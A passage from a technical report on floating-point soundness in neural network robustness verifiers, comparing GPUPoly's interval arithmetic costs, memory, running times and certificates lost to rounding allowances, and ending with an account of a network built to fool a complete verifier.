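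Their other method splits only the weights across GPUs. Each GPU assembles a layer's full weight matrix just before using it and discards it afterwards. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory on wide fully connected networks fell by 34% to 39%. This would help less with intervals, because each GPU still holds the coefficient matrices in full. For four layers, two GPUs and four coefficient matrices in memory, their memory model predicts that the saving falls from about 12% to 8% if the coefficients become intervals. The model underestimates the measured savings, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

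When its first bounds don't settle a case, α,β-CROWN uses branch-and-bound, which changes the balance again. It splits the problem into subproblems, for example by fixing a ReLU as on or off, and computes bounds for many of them at once. For each neuron and subproblem, it stores a value α, the slope of the lower line under the ReLU. DeepPoly sets this slope to 0 or 1, but α,β-CROWN adjusts it between 0 and 1 to tighten the bound. For one small network, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the weights took about 1.5 MB and the α values about 1.5 GB.

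The α values wouldn't need to become intervals, because any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, and a rounded α is still a valid slope. The coefficients computed from the α values would still need intervals, but total memory would grow by much less than a factor of two where the α values take up most of it.

Verifiers also have settings that save memory. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, includes a limit on how many rival classes the verifier handles at once. This limit is 32 by default and is "constrained by the GPU memory limit". Convolutions use an efficient "patches" mode by default, with a slower "matrix" mode for architectures that "patches" doesn't support.

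Another setting makes all intermediate neurons in a layer share the same set of α values. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, this can save memory on very large models but makes the bounds slightly looser. A user who runs short of memory after switching to intervals could accept looser bounds instead of a longer running time, but may lose certificates for inputs with small margins.

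## Operations and running time

Müller and colleagues say only that floating-point soundness "more than doubles" the number of operations. In GPUPoly's source code, part of which Murray prints, multiplying an interval coefficient by a weight and adding the result to a running total takes eight operations. With ordinary coefficients, it takes one instruction. Running time also depends on the processor, the matrix library and the number of neurons that need back-substitution, so these counts alone don't determine it.

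### Inside one multiply-add

On current CPUs and GPUs, a fused multiply-add computes a × w + c in a single instruction. GPUPoly splits this into the separate steps described earlier, and the amount of work depends on which factors are intervals:

| Operation | Number × number | Interval × number | Interval × interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Minimum or maximum | 0 | 2 | 6 |
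| Outward pushes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Directed additions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 14 |

The running total is an interval in all three cases. Multiplying two intervals gives four products of endpoints. Finding the smallest product takes three comparisons, and finding the largest takes three more.

Almost all the operations are in the middle column, because back-substitution multiplies interval coefficients by ordinary weights. The verifier multiplies two intervals only when it crosses a ReLU, whose slope may be an interval, and when it evaluates an expression on the range of allowed inputs. These steps take comparatively few operations. If the next layer has 500 neurons, each coefficient takes part in 500 multiply-adds at the affine step, or 4,000 operations. At the ReLU step, it takes part in only one or two multiply-adds, at 14 operations each.

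The phrase "more than doubles" fits several ways of counting. By convention, a fused multiply-add counts as two floating-point operations, a multiplication and an addition. GPUPoly's two products and two additions are twice as many. Counting the minimum and maximum raises the factor to three, and counting the pushes as well raises it to four. In instructions, the factor is at least eight, and in practice it is higher because Nvidia GPUs have no single instruction for the push. GPUPoly instead calls the library function nextafter, which treats the number's bits as an integer, adds or subtracts one, and handles special cases such as zero separately.

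### A floor of two

If the verifier knows the sign of the weight and makes no allowance for execution rounding, two instructions are enough. For w ≥ 0:

new lower end = w × (lower end) + (lower total), rounded down

new upper end = w × (upper end) + (upper total), rounded up

For a negative weight, the two ends of the coefficient interval swap places. Each end of the resulting interval is computed by one fused multiply-add with directed rounding, so it is rounded only once, and in the safe direction. At least two instructions are needed because each end needs its own result.

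If the three-digit machine from the earlier example multiplies the coefficient [0.333, 0.334] by the weight 0.7 and adds the product to a running total of exactly 0.1, the exact result is [0.3331, 0.3338]. The two directed instructions return [0.333, 0.334]. GPUPoly's method rounds the products to 0.233 and 0.234, widens them to 0.232 and 0.235, and returns [0.332, 0.335]. This interval is three times as wide, but it also covers the rounding of the network's own product.

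The six remaining operations have three causes:

| Cause | Added operations | Total so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two ends instead of one number | — | 2 |
| No check of the weight's sign | 1 minimum, 1 maximum | 4 |
| Execution rounding | 2 pushes | 6 |
| The push falls between product and addition, so they can't be fused | 2 | 8 |

Checking the sign would save little on a GPU. GPU threads run in groups that execute the same instruction. If threads in a group hold weights of opposite sign, a branch makes the whole group run both versions. The code could instead select the correct endpoint of the coefficient without a branch, but that takes two selections, as many operations as computing the minimum and maximum.

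Execution rounding therefore accounts for about half of the eight operations. But the pushes also cover GPUPoly's own error in computing each product, so GPUPoly saves some work by rounding each product to nearest once and using the result for either end.

### The whole analysis

Using intervals multiplies the number of instructions by a constant, so the total is still of order n²N³ for n affine layers of at most N neurons.

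In a network with six affine layers of 500 neurons each, back-substitution without early termination crosses one earlier layer when it starts from the second layer, two from the third, and so on, for a total of 15 crossings. Each crossing takes 500³ = 125 million multiply-adds, so one set of bounds needs about 1.9 billion. This takes about 1.9 billion instructions with ordinary coefficients and at least 15 billion with GPUPoly's intervals. Doubling the width of every layer would multiply either count by eight.

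If running time were proportional to the number of instructions, a sound verifier could handle networks of width 500 in the time a verifier with ordinary coefficients takes on networks of width 1,000.

### Why operation counts do not predict time

A processor spends time moving data as well as doing arithmetic. In a large matrix product, it uses each coefficient hundreds of times after loading it, so arithmetic usually limits the speed and extra instructions add to the running time. At a ReLU step, it uses each coefficient only once or twice, so memory traffic limits the speed, and intervals roughly double the step's running time because they double the data.

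The running time of an interval matrix product on a CPU can differ greatly from what its operation count suggests. *Fast Interval Matrix Multiplication* (Rump, 2011) compares three ways to multiply an ordinary matrix by an interval matrix. The last column gives the time for matrices of dimension 1,000, relative to one ordinary product from a well-tuned library.

| Method | Multiply-adds per term | Changes of rounding mode | Relative time |
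| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical interval loop | 2 | 2n³ | 716 |
| Knüppel's method | 2 | 2n² | 30 |
| Midpoint-radius | 3 | 2 | 3.4 |

Knüppel's method achieves the two-operation minimum in practice. It checks the sign of each weight once, then applies that weight to a whole row of intervals. It needs a third fewer multiply-adds than the midpoint-radius method but takes about nine times as long.

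The classical interval loop is slow partly because it changes the rounding direction for every term. A CPU typically keeps this direction as a setting, which is slow to change. A hand-written loop also lacks the tuning of the fastest matrix products, which come from implementations of BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), a standard set of routines that manufacturers adapt to each processor. These implementations cut matrices into blocks that fit in fast memory and spread the work over several cores. Rump (1999) concluded in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic* that the scope for optimising code matters far more than the operation count.

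Slowdowns in the hundreds should not carry over to GPUPoly, because each instruction on an Nvidia GPU specifies its own rounding direction. The program can round one sum down and the next one up without changing a setting. GPUPoly also recovers some of the tuning, because Müller and colleagues placed their multiply-add inside CUTLASS, Nvidia's template library for matrix products, which divides the matrices into blocks.

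#### Libraries

GPUPoly must control rounding, so it cannot use standard matrix libraries, and even on CPUs this control can be unreliable. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) notes that interval programs need a BLAS library that respects the rounding mode set before the call. It also cites a report that MATLAB resets the processor's control word after each external call, which would undo the chosen rounding mode.

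The restriction still affects current verifiers. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Tsao and Talbot, says that PyTorch doesn't support controlled rounding modes. PyRAT uses directed rounding on CPUs, but its GPU version runs on PyTorch and so loses the soundness guarantee. PyRAT users have to choose between soundness and GPU speed, and giving up the GPU may add much more running time than the extra operations do.

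Smooth activation functions add rounding error of their own. CuInterval's *On rounding of intervals*, which documents an interval library for Nvidia GPUs, explains that the built-in mathematical functions round to nearest and that some aren't accurate to the last digit. The library therefore has to widen their results by the largest error that Nvidia specifies. ReLU doesn't need this widening because computing max(0, x) involves no rounding.

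#### Tensor cores and float64

Modern GPUs get much of their speed from tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of matrices in one instruction. GPUPoly's multiply-add can't run on them because it must compare and adjust each product before adding it, and programs can't access the individual products inside a tensor core.

A method without that intermediate step could use tensor cores if they rounded in the right direction. Nvidia's instruction set lets a program choose the rounding direction for float64 tensor-core products, but not for products in shorter formats, which are much faster. The V100 that Müller and colleagues used has no float64 tensor cores.

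Using float64 also slows arithmetic by an amount that depends on the GPU. A V100 performs float64 arithmetic at half its float32 rate, but the A10 in Murray's tests performs it at one sixty-fourth. On an A10, a verifier that moves from float32 numbers to float64 intervals could therefore slow down more because of the switch to float64 than because of the intervals.

### Midpoint-radius products

An interval can also take the form of a midpoint and a radius. ⟨m, r⟩ contains every number within r of m, so [2, 4] becomes ⟨3, 1⟩. The rule for multiplication is

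⟨a, α⟩ × ⟨b, β⟩ = ⟨ab, |a|β + α|b| + αβ⟩.

If the second factor is an ordinary weight w, its radius is zero and the product is ⟨aw, α|w|⟩. The sign of w affects only the midpoint, so the multiplication requires no comparison of products or swapping of endpoints.

For example, the coefficients [2, 4] and [−1, 1] are ⟨3, 1⟩ and ⟨0, 1⟩ in midpoint-radius form. With weights 2 and −3, their weighted sum has midpoint 3 × 2 + 0 × (−3) = 6 and radius 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5, which gives [1, 11]. Computing with the endpoints gives the same interval, since [4, 8] + [−3, 3] = [1, 11].

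The same rule works for whole matrices. If M holds the midpoints of the coefficients, R their radii and F the weights, the verifier needs three ordinary matrix products:

1. It computes M × F with every operation rounded down.
2. It computes M × F again with every operation rounded up. The exact product lies between the two results.
3. It computes R × |F| rounded up, where |F| holds the absolute values of the weights.

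The new midpoint is halfway between the first two results. The new radius is the distance from the midpoint to the lower result plus the third product, again rounded up. Each step can be a call to a standard library if the library follows the rounding mode. *An a posteriori verification method for generalized real-symmetric eigenvalue problems* (2019) uses the same three products for large electronic-structure calculations on distributed computers, where the routine that adds partial sums from different machines must also follow the rounding mode.

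#### How much wider the intervals become

The multiplication rule can overestimate the result when both factors are intervals. The square of [0, 2], treated as a product of two independent factors, is exactly [0, 4], with radius 2. The midpoint-radius rule gives ⟨1, 1⟩ × ⟨1, 1⟩ = ⟨1, 3⟩, or [−2, 4], with radius 3. Rump proved that this factor of 1.5 is the worst case. If the radii are at most e and f times the size of the midpoints, the factor is at most

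1 + ef/(e + f).

For intervals with a radius of 1% of the midpoint, the limit is 1.005.

| Product | Ordinary matrix products | Worst-case growth in radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number × number | 2 | 1 |
| Interval × number | 3 | 1 |
| Interval × interval | 4 or 5 | 1.5 |
| Interval × interval, tighter version | 9 | 1.18 |

These limits do not account for rounding. Rump's first algorithm for multiplying two interval matrices used five matrix products. *Numerical Computations and Computer Assisted Proofs of Periodic Orbits* (2016) describes a version that uses four, for matrices of dimension about 5,000. The tighter version, which uses nine, comes from *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication*.

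A verifier would mostly use the second row of the table. The weights are ordinary numbers, so e is zero and the formula gives a factor of exactly 1. Back-substitution through an affine layer therefore avoids the overestimation that deters some users of midpoint-radius arithmetic.

#### Measured times

The running time of a midpoint-radius product is nearly proportional to the number of ordinary matrix products it requires. The Institute for Reliable Computing, which Rump heads, publishes CPU timings for its MATLAB toolbox INTLAB. For matrices of dimension 10,000, an ordinary product took 22 seconds. A verified product took 45 seconds for two ordinary matrices, 67 for an ordinary and an interval matrix, and 86 for two interval matrices, or about 2, 3 and 4 times as long as the ordinary product.

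In Rump's 2011 comparison, the running-time factor for multiplying an ordinary matrix by an interval matrix fell from 4.2 at dimension 100 to 3.3 at dimension 2,000. Computing absolute values, midpoints and radii takes time proportional to n², which becomes a smaller share of the total as n grows because the matrix products take time proportional to n³.

These figures suggest that a sound verifier with good library support could take about three times as long as an unsound one to process affine layers. This estimate covers only the verifier's own rounding, but allowing for execution rounding needn't add a product. GPUPoly's pushes add up to an amount proportional to |M| × |F|, so a verifier could add a small multiple of |M| to R before the third product.

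#### Obstacles on a GPU

Nvidia's standard matrix library always rounds to nearest, so the first two products wouldn't bracket the exact answer. A verifier could instead compute M × F once, rounding to nearest, and add a bound on the error. Rump proves that for sums of k products, the error is at most about (k + 2)u times the computed value of |M| × |F|, provided the machine adds the terms in the same order in both products, which a GPU library may not guarantee. The classical bound, which uses γₖ and the exact value of |M| × |F|, holds for any order but is somewhat larger.

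Such formulas must cover the worst case, whereas directed rounding reflects the errors that actually occur. In Rump's 1999 tests on random sums of 1,000 products, the error radius from directed rounding averaged 1.2% of the radius from the classical formula. For sums of ten products, it was 20%. A verifier that switched to the formula would run faster but produce wider intervals, particularly for large layers.

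Sparse convolutions are less of a problem because GPUPoly already stores their coefficients as dense blocks. Müller and colleagues don't report trying a midpoint-radius version, so its speed inside GPUPoly is unknown.

### GPUPoly against other verifiers

Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with the CPU version of DeepPoly and with CROWN-IBP, a faster but less precise verifier that runs on GPUs. They used two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Some networks had standard training, while others had PGD training, which uses adversarial examples, or DiffAI training, which aims to make robustness easier to prove. The table gives some of the median times per image.

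| Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly | CROWN-IBP | GPUPoly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 3,010 | Standard | 8.3 s | 0.13 ms | 9.1 ms |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,000 | Standard | 271 s | 0.30 ms | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 230,000 | DiffAI | 309 s | 0.90 ms | 4.5 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | — | 60 s | 397 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | — | 26 s | 16.9 ms |
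| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | — | 59 s | 34.5 ms |

GPUPoly was roughly 900 to 68,000 times faster than DeepPoly on the networks where both ran. Both verifiers use interval coefficients, so the speedup comes from the GPU, the dense blocks and early termination, and does not measure how much time intervals add.

CROWN-IBP isn't floating-point sound, but it also does much less work than GPUPoly. It bounds the hidden neurons with interval arithmetic and uses back-substitution only from the last layer. On ConvSuper it was almost 900 times faster than GPUPoly, and most of that difference must come from the back-substitutions it skips. However, it certified none of the 9,901 correctly classified images, while GPUPoly certified 8,885.

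On the residual networks trained with DiffAI, GPUPoly was instead the faster verifier. It was about 1,700 times faster than CROWN-IBP on ResNet34, even though only GPUPoly was sound. CROWN-IBP didn't support residual networks, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own version, without many of the original's optimisations. Because the sound verifier can be hundreds of times slower or over a thousand times faster, this comparison can't reveal the slowdown caused by soundness, which is probably less than tenfold.

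Early termination has the largest effect in these results. The median time for ResNet18 was 397 seconds after PGD training but 16.9 milliseconds after DiffAI training, even though the DiffAI-trained network was tested with a larger perturbation. DiffAI training leaves few unsettled neurons, so GPUPoly can drop most rows. Müller and colleagues report on their poster that GPUPoly takes as long as DeepPoly on PGD-trained networks because it can skip so little.

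Median running times also don't reflect the slow cases. Early termination usually succeeds on DiffAI networks, but when it fails, the running time can be orders of magnitude higher. Interval coefficients would add little to the typical running time on such a network but much more to the slowest cases, where back-substitution takes most of the time.

### Two builds of GPUPoly

Murray's timings come closer to a controlled comparison. To study certificates for float32 execution, Murray kept GPUPoly's float64 analysis and changed only the outward push. The original moves each product p to the next float64 number. The modified build moves it by

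u|p| + v,

where u is the float32 unit roundoff, 2⁻²⁴, and v is the smallest positive float32 number. Each push then takes one multiplication and two additions, all with directed rounding, so the eight operations per multiply-add become twelve.

Murray ran both builds on an A10 with dense networks for five image tasks. The tasks were MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST, which shows clothing, and two versions of EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters. The times are means per image.

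| Network | As shipped | Modified push | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 104 ms | 92 ms | 12% |
| Fashion MNIST | 231 ms | 204 ms | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 195 ms | 172 ms | 12% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 163 ms | 142 ms | 13% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 631 ms | 547 ms | 13% |

The build with more listed operations was faster on every network. One call to nextafter evidently takes longer than three float64 operations, even on a GPU with slow float64 arithmetic. Early termination is unlikely to explain the speedup, because the faster build's larger outward adjustment widens the bounds, which yields fewer certificates and can leave more neurons for back-substitution.

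If the rest of the program takes the same time in both builds, the original pushes account for at least 12% to 13% of GPUPoly's running time, since their replacement also takes time. Allowing for execution rounding therefore takes at least that share of the shipped code's running time. Part of that time is due to the implementation, since a similar formula with float64 constants could replace nextafter in the original. Murray ran such a build and found the same verdicts as the shipped version on every input, but gives no times for it.

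Both builds store two endpoints for every coefficient, compare products, round additions in two directions and allow for execution rounding, so the difference between them doesn't measure the overhead of intervals.

Absolute times also depend heavily on the hardware. GPUPoly took about 9 ms on the V100 for a network with layers of 500 neurons, but 104 ms or more on the A10 for Murray's networks, whose hidden layers have at most 512. A likely reason is that the V100 has more than ten times the float64 throughput of the A10. The networks, perturbation sizes and averages also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the GPU alone.

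### Switching soundness off

No published experiment appears to switch floating-point soundness off in a verifier of this kind while keeping everything else the same.

Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, state that interval arithmetic increases running time only minimally over floating-point evaluation. They timed several interval methods on CPUs and GPUs, but report no timings for ordinary floating-point evaluation. Their claim also concerns a single forward pass, which takes far less computation than back-substitution. On the GPU, that pass took 0.5 ms for three layers of 50 neurons and only 0.9 ms for four layers of 1,024. Fixed overheads, such as starting each GPU routine, probably take up most of the time at that size, so even a large increase in arithmetic would barely change the total.

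GPUPoly has a compile-time option, STRONG_FP_SOUNDNESS, that controls part of its floating-point soundness protection. The option selects the multiply-add with the outward pushes, and builds without it have a W instead of an S in their version number. Murray didn't time a build without the option. Murray also ran a build with both constants in the modified push set to zero, which removes the allowance for execution rounding, but reports only its verdicts. Its running time would be hard to interpret anyway, because the program may still perform the multiplications and additions with zero.

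A clean test would need at least three builds of GPUPoly on the same GPU, in the same floating-point format. The first would use ordinary coefficients and fused multiply-adds, the second would use intervals with directed rounding only, and the third would add the pushes. Each build would have to process the same rows, because a difference in early termination could affect running time much more than the difference in arithmetic. The test should also include a network whose coefficient matrix exceeds the GPU's memory, where intervals nearly double the number of passes.

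If memory traffic limits the verifier's speed, a slowdown of about a factor of two is plausible. If arithmetic limits it, the instruction count suggests a factor of eight or more for the current code, and the CPU timings suggest that about three is achievable for verifier rounding. A verifier that now runs float32 products on tensor cores could slow down far more, because it would also give up the tensor cores and its current number format.

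## Certificates lost to rounding allowances

Allowing for rounding lowers a verifier's bounds on the margins, so the verifier can no longer certify any input that would have passed by less than the reduction. More memory or a faster GPU can't recover these certificates. The number lost depends on the size of the reduction and on how many inputs would have passed only narrowly.

### The error in one dot product

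The standard worst-case error bound for a dot product of n terms, introduced earlier, is γₙ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, derive it by tracing each product through the sum. A machine that adds from left to right rounds the first product once when computing it and again at each of the n − 1 additions, for n rounding errors in total. The last product picks up only two, but the bound allows n for every product.

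γₙ is close to nu when nu is small. For 512 terms, γₙ is 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ in float64, 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ in float32 and 0.28 in float16. If the terms partly cancel, so that they add up to 1 but their absolute values add up to 100, the relative error can reach 100γₙ.

### Compounding through width and depth

GPUPoly widens each product slightly and rounds the sums outwards instead of using this formula, but cancellation affects its intervals in the same way. Terms cancel when back-substitution adds up the products for each new coefficient, as Müller and colleagues note, but the widths of their intervals always add up.

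Suppose a new coefficient is the sum of n products of equal size and random sign. The sum is typically about √n times the size of one product, while its interval is n times as wide as that of one product. If ρ is the half-width of a typical interval relative to its coefficient, and the verifier widens each product by u on either side, crossing one layer gives

new ρ = √n × (ρ + u).

Width therefore sets the growth per layer, and depth sets how many times it applies. With 100 neurons per layer, ρ grows at least tenfold at each layer:

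| Layers crossed | ρ with float64 allowance | ρ with float32 allowance | ρ with float16 allowance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.054 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.066 | 540 |
| 8 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.6 | 54,000 |

When ρ exceeds 1, a typical interval contains zero and GPUPoly replaces the whole term with a constant. The formula then no longer applies, so a value above 1 indicates only that the linear bounds have broken down.

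Real networks can do much better than this calculation suggests. A neuron whose ReLU is always off contributes nothing, which reduces the effective n, and trained weights have neither equal sizes nor random signs. The calculation explains why the floating-point format matters so much in deep networks, but it doesn't predict the loss for a particular network.

The last step of back-substitution makes matters worse because an error in a pixel's coefficient multiplies the whole pixel value, while a perturbation changes that value by at most ε. For a pixel value of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a radius ε of 0.0025, the uncertainty in the coefficient lowers the bound by as much as the perturbation does even if ρ is only 0.5%.

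### Measured losses in GPUPoly

Murray measured the loss on the five dense image classifiers used for the timings above. They have 8 to 12 hidden layers of 128 to 512 neurons and run in float32. Murray tested every image in each test set: 10,000 each for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, 18,800 for EMNIST-Balanced and 116,323 for EMNIST-ByClass.

Murray's own certifier measures perturbations by Euclidean distance, so Murray converted its radii to those of L∞ balls that fit inside the Euclidean ones. The converted radii are small, at 0.0107 for MNIST and both EMNIST networks, 0.0089 for Fashion MNIST and 0.0025 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 radius is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel value.

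The table gives verified robust accuracy in three configurations. The middle one is Murray's modified build, which analyses the network in float64 but widens each product by the float32 unit roundoff.

| Network | Float64 analysis, float64 execution | Float64 analysis, float32 execution | GPUPoly's float32 mode | Share kept in the middle configuration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% | 99.6% |
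| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% | 7.3% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% | 70.0% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% | 1.3% |

In float64, the allowance for execution rounding lost no certificates. Murray ran GPUPoly as shipped and then with the allowance set to zero, and the verdict was the same for every image. Both builds still used intervals and outward rounding, so the comparison doesn't measure the loss from verifier rounding. That loss is probably negligible too, since a float64 rounding error in the verifier is about as large as the allowance that made no difference.

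GPUPoly's float32 mode was nearly useless on four of the five networks. On Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, it verified 0.02% of images, or two out of 10,000. Running the analysis in float64 while still allowing for float32 execution recovered most of the lost certificates on MNIST and EMNIST-ByClass, but few on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-Balanced. Every image verified in float32 mode also passed in this middle configuration, and every image that passed there also passed in float64, so larger allowances removed certificates without adding any.

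The pattern partly fits the compounding argument. The MNIST and EMNIST-Balanced networks both have eight hidden layers, but each layer has 128 neurons in the MNIST network and 512 in the EMNIST-Balanced network. The MNIST network kept almost all its certificates, while the EMNIST-Balanced network kept about one in eighty.

The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-ByClass networks have identical hidden layers but kept 7.3% and 70.0% of their certificates, so architecture can't be the whole explanation. CIFAR-10 has about four times as many inputs and a radius about a quarter as large, so errors in the input coefficients matter more relative to the perturbation. Its images may also have had less margin to spare. Five networks are too few to separate these causes.

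Murray also ran the float64 analysis with an allowance for float16 execution, and it certified no images at the test radius. On three networks, the allowance made the bounds so wide that GPUPoly couldn't determine the class of any image even with no perturbation. It could do so for four images on Fashion MNIST and 6,244 on MNIST.

All five networks are dense and were trained to limit how strongly their outputs respond to changes in the input. This training suits Murray's certifier rather than GPUPoly. Convolutional networks, or networks trained for GPUPoly's kind of analysis, might lose a different share of their certificates.

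### Why the middle configuration is generous

The middle configuration allows for float32 rounding in the network's products but not in its additions. GPUPoly as shipped covers additions by doing them in the network's own format and rounding outwards. In the modified build, the analysis adds in float64 while the network adds in float32. An addition in the network can have a relative error of 2⁻²⁴, but the analysis covers only about 2⁻⁵³.

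For a layer with 512 inputs, a product can go through up to 512 roundings, and this configuration covers only one of them at float32 size. It also ignores the rounding of the input to float32. It assumes that the network rounds to nearest, whereas GPUPoly's own modes cover every rounding direction.

The configuration is therefore not a sound float32 verifier. Murray chose it to favour GPUPoly, since covering the additions would have meant changing more of the code. A version that also covered the additions could certify at most as many images as the middle column shows.

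GPUPoly's float32 mode, by contrast, overstates the loss from execution rounding. It does its own calculations in float32, so it also loses certificates to verifier rounding that a float64 analysis would avoid. The loss under a float64 analysis that fully covered float32 execution probably lies between the two columns. For CIFAR-10 this range is narrow, from 0.02% to 3.00%. For EMNIST-ByClass it runs from 0.00% to 52.13%, so the true loss there remains unclear.

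### Float64 certificates for float32 networks

If a user runs GPUPoly in float64 to avoid losing certificates but deploys the network in float32, the certificates don't allow for the larger rounding errors of the deployed network. The weights are the same, because float64 can represent every float32 number exactly, but a float32 operation can have a relative error 2²⁹ (about 540 million) times as large as that of a float64 operation.

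Such a certificate still has real-arithmetic soundness, but not execution soundness in float32. On these networks, GPUPoly therefore provided real-arithmetic soundness without measurable loss, but requiring execution soundness in float32 removed between 0.4% and 98.7% of the certificates, even under the generous accounting.

### How pessimistic the worst case is

Worst-case bounds assume that every rounding error is as large as possible and shifts the result in the same direction. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) calls these bounds pessimistic because they cannot account for rounding errors that cancel. Probabilistic analysis treats the errors as random variables with mean zero, in which case the sum of n errors typically grows in proportion to √n rather than n.

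Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, apply both approaches to whole networks. They bound the backward error, the smallest relative change to the weights and input that would make exact arithmetic produce the computed output. For a layer with 784 inputs in float32, leaving out the activation function's own rounding, the main terms are:

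| Assumption | Main term | Value for n = 784 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | nu | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Random rounding errors | λ√n u | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ with λ = 1 |
| Random rounding errors, and random weights with mean zero | cu, with c about 2.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The constant λ sets the confidence level, and a larger λ gives a safer but looser bound.

Beuzeville and colleagues trained a fully connected network on Fashion MNIST and compared its float32 and float64 results on ten test images after each round of training. The √n bound followed the behaviour of the errors but was rather pessimistic. The bound for mean-zero weights came much closer, because trained weights often average near zero. In a separate test with random positive weights, the √n bound matched the errors almost exactly, so how pessimistic a bound is depends on the weights as well as the arithmetic.

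The gap between theoretical bounds and observed differences is wider in larger models. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check whether a remote provider ran a network correctly, which requires knowing how much results from correct runs can differ. They ran several models in float32 on four types of GPU and compared the differences with theoretical bounds for each operator (a single step such as a matrix product).

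| Model | Typical measured difference | Typical theoretical bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large (language) | 10⁻⁶ or less | 10⁻³ |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| ResNet-152 (images) | about 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁵, with some much larger |

For the two language models, the bounds were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the measured differences. For ResNet-152, the bounds and differences were usually about the same size, so worst-case bounds aren't always far off. These measurements compare GPUs with one another, not with exact arithmetic, so they miss any error the GPUs share.

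Yao and colleagues also leave out compounding, bounding each operator separately because they consider it impractical to carry bounds through a deep network. The measured differences stayed roughly level from the first operators to the last, apart from isolated spikes. But a verifier's worst-case allowances can grow at every layer, so the gap between allowances and measured differences could be much wider for a whole network than for one operator.

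In the same work, Yao and colleagues added artificial errors throughout each network, kept every error within its loose worst-case bound, and searched for a combination that changed the prediction to a chosen class. On BERT-large they succeeded in 14.6% to 58.6% of attempts, depending on how close the chosen class already was to being predicted. With limits based on measured differences, they never succeeded. A verifier that allowed every error within the worst-case bounds couldn't certify the affected inputs even at radius zero, much as GPUPoly failed on unperturbed images with the float16 allowance.

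### Why a proof needs the worst case

Rounding to nearest is deterministic, so the same machine adding the same numbers in the same order makes the same errors every time, and those errors can all have the same sign. Suppose a float32 program starts with 2²⁴ and adds 1 a thousand times. Float32 rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴, so the sum never changes and the final error is 1,000, close to the worst-case bound of about 1,001. If the errors had random signs, the final error would typically be about 32.

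Ipsen and Zhou found a similar failure in their experiments. For long vectors of non-negative numbers, the expression they derived by assuming independent rounding errors stopped being an upper bound. They derived another bound that doesn't require independence but still assumes that the errors average zero. They also acknowledge an old objection to the whole approach, that rounding errors apparently don't behave like random variables.

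Beuzeville and colleagues point out that stochastic rounding, which picks the rounding direction at random, satisfies the assumptions behind the √n bound for matrix products. The bound can still fail, with probability at most 2exp(−λ²/2) for a single weight and at most that value times the number of weights for a whole network.

Their fully connected network has about 897,000 weights. To keep the chance of failure below one in a million, λ must be about 7.5. For a layer with 500 inputs, the bound then falls from 500u to about 168u, only a threefold improvement. With λ = 1, the value used in their experiments, the formula gives no guarantee for the network as a whole.

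This probability also applies to one run on one input, whereas a certificate covers every input in the ball. An attacker can search the ball for an input whose rounding errors add up instead of cancelling, so a low failure rate on a typical input doesn't rule out a false certificate.

Limits based on measurements could also be exceeded by an input outside the sample. Yao and colleagues derived their limits from 50 inputs per model, then tripled the limits as a safety margin, but this does not remove the risk. In their protocol, a result that exceeds the theoretical bound fails outright, but the measured limits are enforced only by a committee vote, which requires an honest majority.

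## What the intervals guarantee, and where the guarantee fails

Interval coefficients are meant to prevent false certificates. They work well against rounding errors in the verifier's calculations, but less reliably against those in the deployed network. Researchers have produced false certificates from both kinds of error.

### Rounding in the verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, attacked MIPVerify, which is designed to settle every case by passing the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. Their smallest network has one input and contains a neuron whose largest value is ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. A solver that evaluates ω + 1 − ω in float64 gets 0, so it treats the neuron as always off and misses every input that turns it on. Zombori and colleagues combined 500 values of another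 weight with 17 values of ω, and MIPVerify wrongly reported the network as robust every time, with each of three solvers.

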